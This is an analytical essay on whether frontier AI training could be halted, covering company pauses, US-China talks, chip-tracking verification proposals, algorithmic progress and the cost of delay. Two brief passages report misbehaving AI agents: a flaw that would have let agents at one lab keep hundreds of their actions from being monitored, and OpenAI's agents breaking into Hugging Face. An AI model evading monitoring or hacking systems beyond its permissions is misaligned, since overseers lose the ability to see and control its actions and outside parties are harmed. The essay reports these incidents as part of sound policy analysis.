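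Outside evaluators have begun to examine AI progress inside companies. METR spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. These findings were unflattering to a company asking others to slow down, which is some evidence of METR's independence. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

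METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

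On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has started publishing its models' scores. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

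OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, a problem that checks on those standards would solve. It also says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (both statements are quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Anthropic presumably trained the model well before then, so the release doesn't show that the company took advantage of the pause, but the release did give customers comparing products that week a new reason to choose Anthropic.

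### What governments have done

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but it does not provide the tools that the employees' letter asked for. It calls for safety controls, audits and a committee of each company's board. Amodei welcomes it because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but no court can enforce it and it does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

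A few days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing uses "AI". The channel could help if, say, an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure and Washington had to persuade Beijing that it wasn't a deliberate attack. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* says the channel's usefulness depends on how the two sides define an incident and who answers at each end.

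The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but gives no terms. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

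Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump feels free to talk because he is confident America is ahead.

Amodei's proposed waiting period has no bill or sponsor in Congress. He also wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators in every frontier company, and to let the authorities block models that lack adequate safeguards. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. An earlier draft bill that Anthropic had promoted to congressional staff was much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state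 rules. After the draft leaked in October, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part on state rules.

The three bills Amodei endorses, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, aim to hold back China by restricting its access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would give American companies more room to slow down but wouldn't require them to. The pending bill to pause data-centre construction would slow American companies more directly. California's SB 53, which is already law, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

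Some critics fear that a speed limit would mainly protect the companies that already lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who warns that incumbents with many lawyers would write the rules, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut a model down. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a company trying to join the frontier would have to pay for the same audits as the leaders with far less money.

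Lack of public support doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 69 percent of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question mentioned that more than a thousand technology leaders had asked for one, which probably raised the figure. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Both polls predate the events of 2026. They also don't show how many people would base their vote on the issue, or would still support a pause if they thought China would ignore it.

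### From one company to the whole field

Two companies have shown that they can stop training, fix some of what was wrong and start again without collapsing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay in an essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so we can't tell how much of the rise the essay caused. These pauses are fairly strong evidence against the idea that commercial pressure makes any pause impossible. They are weaker evidence that a company would accept a long pause, because the longest interruption to a major training run so far has lasted weeks and both companies kept selling their products throughout.

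A company can also influence others by example. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same commitment. Example has been less effective at slowing rivals down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, and one of its managers spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company. Even if the delay stops all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, the company will still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before, provided it keeps improving its models twice as fast as a year ago.

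The effect of a nationwide slowdown is unknown, because neither the United States nor China has imposed one. By Amodei's figures, the United States could probably adopt his waiting period and keep its lead, since the delay would be 3.5 to 5 months and the lead is 6 to 12 months. This assumes that China wouldn't speed up, and it would leave little of the lead for a more ambitious slowdown. The political obstacle has also changed somewhat since 2023, when the leading companies ignored a request to pause. Now the heads of two of those companies are asking for common limits, and the president is refusing a slowdown.

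The frontier developers have never all slowed down at the same time, so we can't tell from these episodes whether a joint slowdown would hold. They show only that voluntary pauses by one or two companies haven't led to one. If Anthropic finds in January that its safeguards still aren't good enough, it will have to decide whether to extend its delay while Google and OpenAI compete for its customers, which would be a harder test of what a single company is willing to do.

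## Could a halt be verified and enforced?

Nobody outside Anthropic can check when the company would otherwise have started training its next model. Before stopping its own developers, the Chinese government would want much better evidence than an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, and the US government would want equally good evidence from China. Nearly all the detailed proposals for verification, which means checking that the parties to a halt keep their promises, rely on finding, counting and monitoring computer chips.

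### Why chips are the usual point of control

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but they can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and researchers can take their ideas to another country. Chips are much harder to move or hide in the numbers frontier training requires. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park.

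Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC prints the processors with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build, and ASML gets its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by three Berkeley professors, shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

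Proposals for enforcing a halt usually target computing power, partly because of a 2024 report described in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*. The report suggested a global registry of AI chips, built-in limits on how many other chips each one can connect to, and a "start switch" shared between several parties, any of whom could veto a risky training run.

The United States has used the supply chain against China since October 2022, when it tightened export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It later restricted exports to other countries that might pass the chips on (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of US production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. The institute was warning against selling China better chips, so it had a reason to stress how few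 China can make.

These controls are good evidence that a few governments can keep a superpower short of chips for years. They are weaker evidence that governments could enforce a halt, since Chinese developers have kept working with the chips they have, and the United States never had to give up anything itself. A government can evidently stop a company within its own borders quickly. In 2026 the United States required licences for foreigners to use certain AI models, and the company concerned switched those models off for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice.

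### Five proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft treaty when few people had attempted one. By July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, could compare eight detailed proposals. Both authors work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with human extinction.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete draft of an agreement to halt development. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and research towards superintelligence, and every sizeable group of AI chips would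 have to be in a monitored data centre. Researchers usually count such chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would give the same computing power.

In a shorter paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, three of the same researchers (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) list the measures that different plans would need. They also sketch a simpler plan of their own, which is to stop making new AI chips worldwide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, a registry of chip locations, and controls on exports and production.

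In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making "inference-only" chips, which run finished models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. Scientists could still use the older chips for declared research at internationally governed sites.

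The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July, would let development go much further before a pause. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that tests the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and said that avoiding the risks is necessary to enjoy the benefits.

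| Proposal | What it bans | Threshold | Who checks | What deters cheating | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs; research towards superintelligence | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10^22; at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | A technical body, plus American and Chinese checks of their own | Diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions, then disruption of the project | Until superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps decades |
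| Hardwired pause (Mint) | Making chips that can train frontier models; training such models | Depends on what a chip can do, with no single FLOP limit | States, using a census of chips and strict monitoring of factories | Losing the benefits of future cooperation | About ten years |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Frontier development beyond top human experts | A level of capability | Inspectors who count chips and audit data centres | The other side's chance to respond in time | 2035 to 2040 |
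| Production moratorium (Barnett and colleagues) | Making new AI chips | No new cutting-edge chips | Rival states, from outside the factories | No penalty specified | No fixed end; might delay dangerous AI by decades |
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Training runs above a ceiling | 10^25 FLOP | Auditors, using registries of chips and customers | Blocked training runs, seized chips, fines | Temporary, with no fixed length |

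Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling, but Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, later recorded it as their limit.

### Defining what is banned

The draft agreement would ban training runs starting at 10^24 FLOP, while two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher. The lower limit would forbid repeating training runs that companies have already done, such as DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount.

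A limit on compute is crude, but a developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before starting it. Tests of what a model can do come only after the model exists, and they may miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore use such tests only to adjust the compute limit. If a new model reached a given standard with less compute than earlier ones, regulators would lower the limit.

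OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity have a similar problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a temporary limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing down. A model could score badly at predicting text and still be very capable, and the measure ignores improvements made after pretraining.

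Compute limits can also miss improvements. A finished model often gives better answers if it does more computing on each question, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing laws with compute thresholds count only training. The draft agreement partly allows for this by separately banning more than 10^23 FLOP of additional training on an existing model. But if running a model for longer could make it dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well.

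### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: finding hidden chips, keeping new chips under control, and making sure nobody uses monitored chips for forbidden work. They think the last two are solvable for now, so how well a halt can be enforced depends mainly on the smallest hidden project inspectors could detect.

Most chips leave records. The research group Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It has traced only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, but it looked only for large sites, and governments could also consult tax records and customs declarations. Fithian points out that a business that spends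 $10 million on computers will normally tell the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction.

Satellite images can also reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit each one, but there may be 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

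Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a halt looks enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is reassuring for now, since Astra reportedly took more than ten times as many chips, most of them presumably faster than an H100. But this estimate applies only if nobody is hiding computing sites. If a government were, sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents couldn't be ruled out, so the threshold for enforcement could be up to ten times higher. About a million chips may be untraceable, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster.

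The 10,000 figure also comes from a single analysis of public images, in which the software found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better because they can intercept communications and recruit informants, and a project with tens of thousands of chips needs many people to build and run it.

Whether 10,000 is small enough depends on which limit governments adopt. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10,000 of them would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only three days to reach 10^24. Governments could therefore rely largely on satellites to enforce the higher limit, but to enforce the lower one they would need ownership records, informants and inspections of fairly small sites. This is presumably why the draft agreement requires monitoring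 for any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and ordinary businesses.

### Controlling new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complicated. They describe a regime in which inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and any factory the inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. If no new chips could escape this tracking, inspectors would need to find hidden ones only once, at the start.

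Verifying that chip production has stopped would be easier than tracking it. Barnett and colleagues note that rival states could use satellite images and electricity consumption to check that a factory was idle, without seeing any trade secrets. But the moratorium would also deprive everyone of new chips for running existing models, and demand for those chips is growing fast.

The hardwired pause is meant to avoid this cost. Inference-only chips already exist on a small scale. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one by the Toronto company Taalas, which permanently etches the weights of a small Meta language model into the silicon. Taalas claimed that it produces text 74 times as fast as a leading Nvidia chip, but nobody had published independent tests. Frontier models are vastly larger, and few customers want a chip that can run only one model, which will soon be out of date. A halt would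 remove the second problem, because existing models would stay current for years.

Inference-only chips would also help in a long pause, because most of the chips added under the hardwired pause would be useless for training. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that the longer both sides keep adding ordinary chips while obeying an agreement, the faster a country that decides to cheat can overtake the frozen frontier. If each side's compute doubles every year of a five-year pause, it ends with 32 times as much, and a secret training run that would have taken 32 months at the start would take one month. The other side would have much less time to notice and respond. Plan A has this weakness unless the two sides also limit the growth of compute or speed up their inspections.

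The transition would still take years. Companies would have to design and mass-produce the new chips, and inspectors would have to monitor millions of old chips that can train AI models until data centres had replaced them.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors could begin with existing technology. Under the draft agreement, they would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, they could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the problem solvable mainly because of this last resort.

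A government acting alone could use a simpler rule. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to use all their compute for inference, leaving none for training. It would still have to check that they complied.

Several research groups want to build the checks into the chips, so that fewer inspectors would be needed and companies could keep more of their work private. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chips that enforce rules agreed by several countries, with a fully open design so that each country can look for hidden flaws. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which circuits throughout the chip would need fresh licences, each signed with a secret cryptographic key. The chip would stop working if the licences stopped arriving.

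These are still designs or early prototypes. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded about forty measures by technical readiness. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or verifiably closing factories. They gave inference-only chips a medium grade and put controls built into chips, including location tracking, in the lowest category. Avellar and Grunewald are somewhat more optimistic about location. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), they think that within about a year governments could introduce checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. More ambitious hardware would take much longer, because engineers need years to design and manufacture new chips and data centres need still longer to replace their old ones (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

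Even the measures with the highest grade are untested between rival states, because no government has yet let a rival's inspectors into a frontier data centre. The closest precedent in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) is from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors to missile sites. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but rerunning part of a training job may reveal some of a company's most valuable secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which leaves a significant gap in the case that a halt is technically feasible.

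The proposals also depend on existing models being safe to use. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a regime much like the draft agreement and would permit inference on the grounds that current models aren't catastrophically dangerous. That has become harder to believe since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the company judged that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. If governments halted training now, they might also have to restrict how the strongest existing models are used, including for research on better AI. Inspectors would then have to distinguish between permitted and banned uses of the same model, which is harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

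### Responding to violations

An agreement needs a response that makes cheating unattractive, but inspectors don't have to catch every cheat. Recall the government that thinks its own project carries only a 10 percent risk of extinction. It gets 63 if both sides slow down, 90 if it rushes alone and 49 if both rush. Suppose that inspectors catch a secret project with probability *d*, early enough that the cheat gains no lead, and that the other side then starts racing too. Cheating is worse than complying if

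49*d* + 90(1 − *d*) < 63

which is true when *d* is more than 27/41, or about 66 percent. If sanctions cost a government that gets caught another 20 points, a 44 percent chance of detection would be enough. So imperfect inspections could deter a government that weighs its options in this way. They would be less reassuring to a rival that thinks a single undetected project could kill everyone.

Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for other countries to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that an agreement holds only while each country could still respond to another's secret advance, and that cheaper monitoring and faster responses would make it last longer. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* proposes a treaty designed to preserve that response time. It borrows from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's equipment and material so that other countries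 would have time to react if it tried to build a bomb. The post argues that the Iran deal collapsed for political reasons unrelated to this design, but even if that is true, a halt to AI would be just as vulnerable to a change of president.

Existing law would do little to help enforce a halt. *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveys forty legal instruments and finds that the White House accord gives no power to stop anything. China's rules on generative AI require companies to stop producing illegal content, which isn't the same as stopping them from training a model. Governments would need to pass new laws before they could carry out a treaty at home.

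### Consent, outsiders and force

None of the international agreements would work without both the United States and China. The hardwired pause assumes both governments want to stop if each can confirm that the other has. Fithian thinks other countries could slow a superpower that openly refused, but that making it stop would be much harder. His co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, told Nautilus that the hardest part of the plan was possibly "just the political willingness to do it".

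Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most other states to join once those two have, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. States that stayed out couldn't obtain AI chips or chipmaking machines. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, member states would use diplomacy and economic sanctions, then "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. That phrase is broad enough to include sabotage and military attack.

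The threat would probably be credible against a small country, which would need imported chips and couldn't easily protect a large data centre. It might also start a war, particularly if the target had a powerful ally or the intelligence was wrong, though the draft includes a process for resolving disputes before anyone acts. Scher and colleagues argue that the coalition couldn't ignore the project because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. This is convincing only if the danger is as great as they believe. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent might reasonably prefer to tolerate the project.

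Using force against the United States or China would be far more dangerous. If either broke the agreement, the other could impose sanctions or resume its own development, but bombing a nuclear power's data centres would risk nuclear war. Barnett and colleagues describe a rival plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which states would deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening from the start to sabotage it. The plan requires less trust than a treaty, but a miscalculation could be much worse.

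Lifland wants an American pause followed by negotiations with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress urged a more modest first step, in which the US government would use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could do this without agreeing to a halt.

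Investors would also resist. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Under most of these proposals, the company could still use the data centres to serve customers, but it presumably agreed to pay for them because it expected better models.

### Other objections

Some critics expect China to escape the supply-chain controls by making everything itself. Fithian replies that China has tried harder to do this than any other country and still depends on foreign components, although it can build the second-best kind of lithography machine. He adds that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. His reply is good for the next few years but weaker for a halt lasting decades, and export controls have given China a strong reason to keep trying. If China joined the agreement, inspectors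 could at least visit its factories.

Another objection is that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, but argue that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might hold more power than any government has had. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near will not be persuaded, since the surveillance would begin at once. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would require much less surveillance than a limit of 10^24. A related worry about the hardwired pause is that it would protect the companies that own the approved models from new competitors. Its proposers would rely on regulation to keep these companies from exploiting their position.

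Scher and colleagues argue that waiting until the danger is clearer would make a halt harder to enforce, as more chips spread around the world and governments acquire reasons to build secret data centres. If developers train a dangerous model in the meantime, inspectors will also have to control its use. These are strong reasons to start registering chips and developing inspection methods soon, but governments could do both without halting training yet.

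The draft agreement's ban on research may be the hardest part to enforce. Without it, better algorithms would eventually bring dangerous training runs below the size that inspectors can detect. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for suspicious changes of job. But a person can think about algorithms without a data centre, and research that makes existing models cheaper to run may also make new ones cheaper to train. Inspectors could probably detect a large organised programme but would be much less likely to notice a few people with a good idea. AI models may also soon be able to do the forbidden research.

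## How long could a halt last, and what would it cost?

Better algorithms would gradually weaken a halt that relies on a fixed compute limit, so how long it could last depends largely on how fast they improve.

### How better methods wear away a limit

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, methods become nearly three times as efficient each year. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the improvement at about sixfold a year. Developers now rarely publish how much compute they use, so anyone estimating the rate has to guess some of the data.

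After somebody has built an AI model, the compute needed to match it falls over time. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who helped write the draft agreement to halt development, has tentatively estimated this "catch-up" progress at between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10,000 times the permitted compute if someone trained it today. If better methods divide that requirement by *r* each year, the gap closes after *t* years, where

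*t* = ln 10,000 / ln *r*

| Yearly improvement | Estimate | Years until the limit allows the model | Years until 10,000 hidden chips could train it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 16-fold | Scher, low | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 60-fold | Scher, high | 2.2 | 1.1 |

With the extremes of Ho and colleagues' interval, the gap would close in about 5.5 or 15.5 years.

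A developer that cheats could train the dangerous model before the gap closes. The last column assumes a limit of 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft agreement, and a secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size that satellites can reliably detect. With today's methods, the site would need about 79 years to train the model. If methods improved threefold a year, then four years into the halt the site could train it within a year.

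The catch-up rates are probably too high for a capability nobody has reached yet. A trailing company can copy the leader's published methods and train on the answers the leader's model gives, but during a halt there would be no dangerous model to copy. The rates are more relevant to models that already exist. Judging by the reported number of chips, training Astra took at least several hundred times the compute that the draft agreement would allow. At catch-up rates, it would take roughly two years before a developer could match Astra without exceeding the limit.

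These estimates also all come from a period when companies were using very large amounts of compute for experiments. Researchers have to try many ideas to find one that works, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. A halt would prevent them from testing at the largest scales. If this slowed improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the 10,000-fold gap would take about 23 years to close.

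But small experiments would remain legal. Under the draft agreement, a group with 16 H100s could complete an unmonitored training run of 10^22 FLOP about every 18 days, and existing AI models could help design the experiments. Scher and colleagues also expect training methods to improve before any agreement takes effect, so a model trained at the draft's compute limit would then be more capable, potentially much more, than one trained with the same compute today.

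Regulators could lower the limit as methods improved. If they divided it by three each year, it would fall from 10^24 to 10^20 FLOP in 8.4 years, and a single H100 can do that much computing in three days. To enforce such a limit, they would have to monitor individual chips.

### Could governments restrict the research too?

The draft agreement's ban on research would also cover work that made the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be narrow, but a mathematician's faster way to train small weather-forecasting models may also work for large language models. She might not know this until she had finished, so a cautious university might tell her not to start.

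Biologists agreed in 1974 to put off certain experiments, but they could still discuss them and publish their ideas. A ban on AI research would have to cover ideas as well, because anyone with enough chips could use a published method. The US government tried this kind of censorship in 1979, when it went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

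A less intrusive policy would forbid large organised research programmes and leave individuals alone. Progress would slow, because teams with plenty of compute can test ideas much faster than a few people with 16 chips, but it wouldn't stop.

Carlsmith argues that a halt would be hard to sustain for decades because algorithmic research is difficult to restrict, many groups could develop AI unsafely, and a new government might withdraw. If the United States and China each had a 5 percent chance of withdrawing in any year, their agreement would have only about an even chance of lasting seven years.

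### What would happen when a pause ended?

A pause on training wouldn't necessarily stop the production of better chips or the discovery of better methods. If developers could suddenly use this accumulated potential, called an overhang, AI might improve very quickly. If the available compute and the efficiency of methods both doubled each year, a training run after a five-year pause could have 4^5, or 1,024, times the effective compute of one at the start. If each grew by only 20 percent a year, it would have about six times as much.

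An overhang could force society to adapt to several years' progress at once and give safety researchers less time to study each new generation of models. It wouldn't normally bring dangerous AI sooner than if there had been no pause, since the jump would at most return AI to where it would have been anyway.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports finding no good example, in several hundred graphs, of a technology that stopped for an outside reason and then quickly returned to its old trend. The search covered two data collections, one with 135 entries and the other with 21 case studies.

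The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang, in which progress catches up quickly after a pause. Cars stopped getting much faster in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the earlier trend. Few people spent much money on the record, and someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if it had mattered more. The discussion under the LessWrong copy, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, includes another possible case, navies between the world wars. Something similar may have happened to the American navy, but not to those of the other great powers.

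AI Impacts gives several possible reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and the people who won it usually try to extend it. Investors move their money elsewhere, and students choose other careers. The makers of an important component may also invest less in improving it once they lose one of their main customers.

Some of these reasons may not apply to AI. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog argued that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which would continue to get cheaper during a pause. If a halt still allowed people to use existing models, chipmakers would also keep many of their customers. An overhang is therefore more likely in AI than the historical search suggests, unless the agreement also restricted chip production or switched factories to chips that can't train frontier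 models.

Governments could release an overhang slowly by raising the training limit in steps. Tripling it each year, for example, would spread a 1,024-fold increase over about six years. But they could do this only if the limit was still in force. If the pause ended because a major power withdrew, companies would probably use all the compute they had.

Some people fear that a pause would last far too long because AI development would be hard to restart. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that only cheaper computing and rising investment drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a period when money and interest disappear. AI would then advance only as fast as computing got cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, developers would wait about 20 years for a thousandfold increase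 in computing that investors might have paid for in a few.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk of a halt lasting extremely long. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let you put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

Grace is probably right about a permanent loss of interest, especially since companies could keep selling existing models. But many people alive now would die during a delay of twenty or thirty years, so wolajacy's argument that a halt would be very harmful doesn't require it to be permanent.

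This worry is also hard to reconcile with the fear of an overhang. If investors abandoned AI and chipmakers cut back, there would be less unused compute when the pause ended, while if compute kept accumulating, a restart would be easy.

### What does a year of delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured ageing and most diseases might save many of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

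His simplest calculation supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A safe superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

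A 97 percent risk would still be a terrible deal for most people. Bostrom accepts that few would stake their lives on a coin toss that could double the years they have left, and his later calculations allow for this reluctance and for waiting while researchers make AI safer. In these calculations, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts out very high and falls slowly. If safety research makes almost no progress, launching early is usually best in his model because waiting achieves little, but at extreme levels of risk it is best never to launch.

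How long to wait depends heavily on the other dangers people face in the meantime. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence is 20 percent now and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Let *m* be the chance each year of dying, or of a catastrophe unrelated to AI. If a safe launch would remove that danger entirely, waiting another year is worthwhile when

(1 − *m*)(1 − 0.9*x*) > 1 − *x*

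This ignores the value of the year itself, which is small compared with a life of 1,400 years.

| Danger while waiting | Chance per year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Death, at the constant rate that gives Bostrom's 40 years | 2.5% | None |
| Death, at the current world average used by Carlsmith | 0.75% | 10 years |
| A catastrophe that ends civilisation, using Carlsmith's figure | 0.1% | 29 years |

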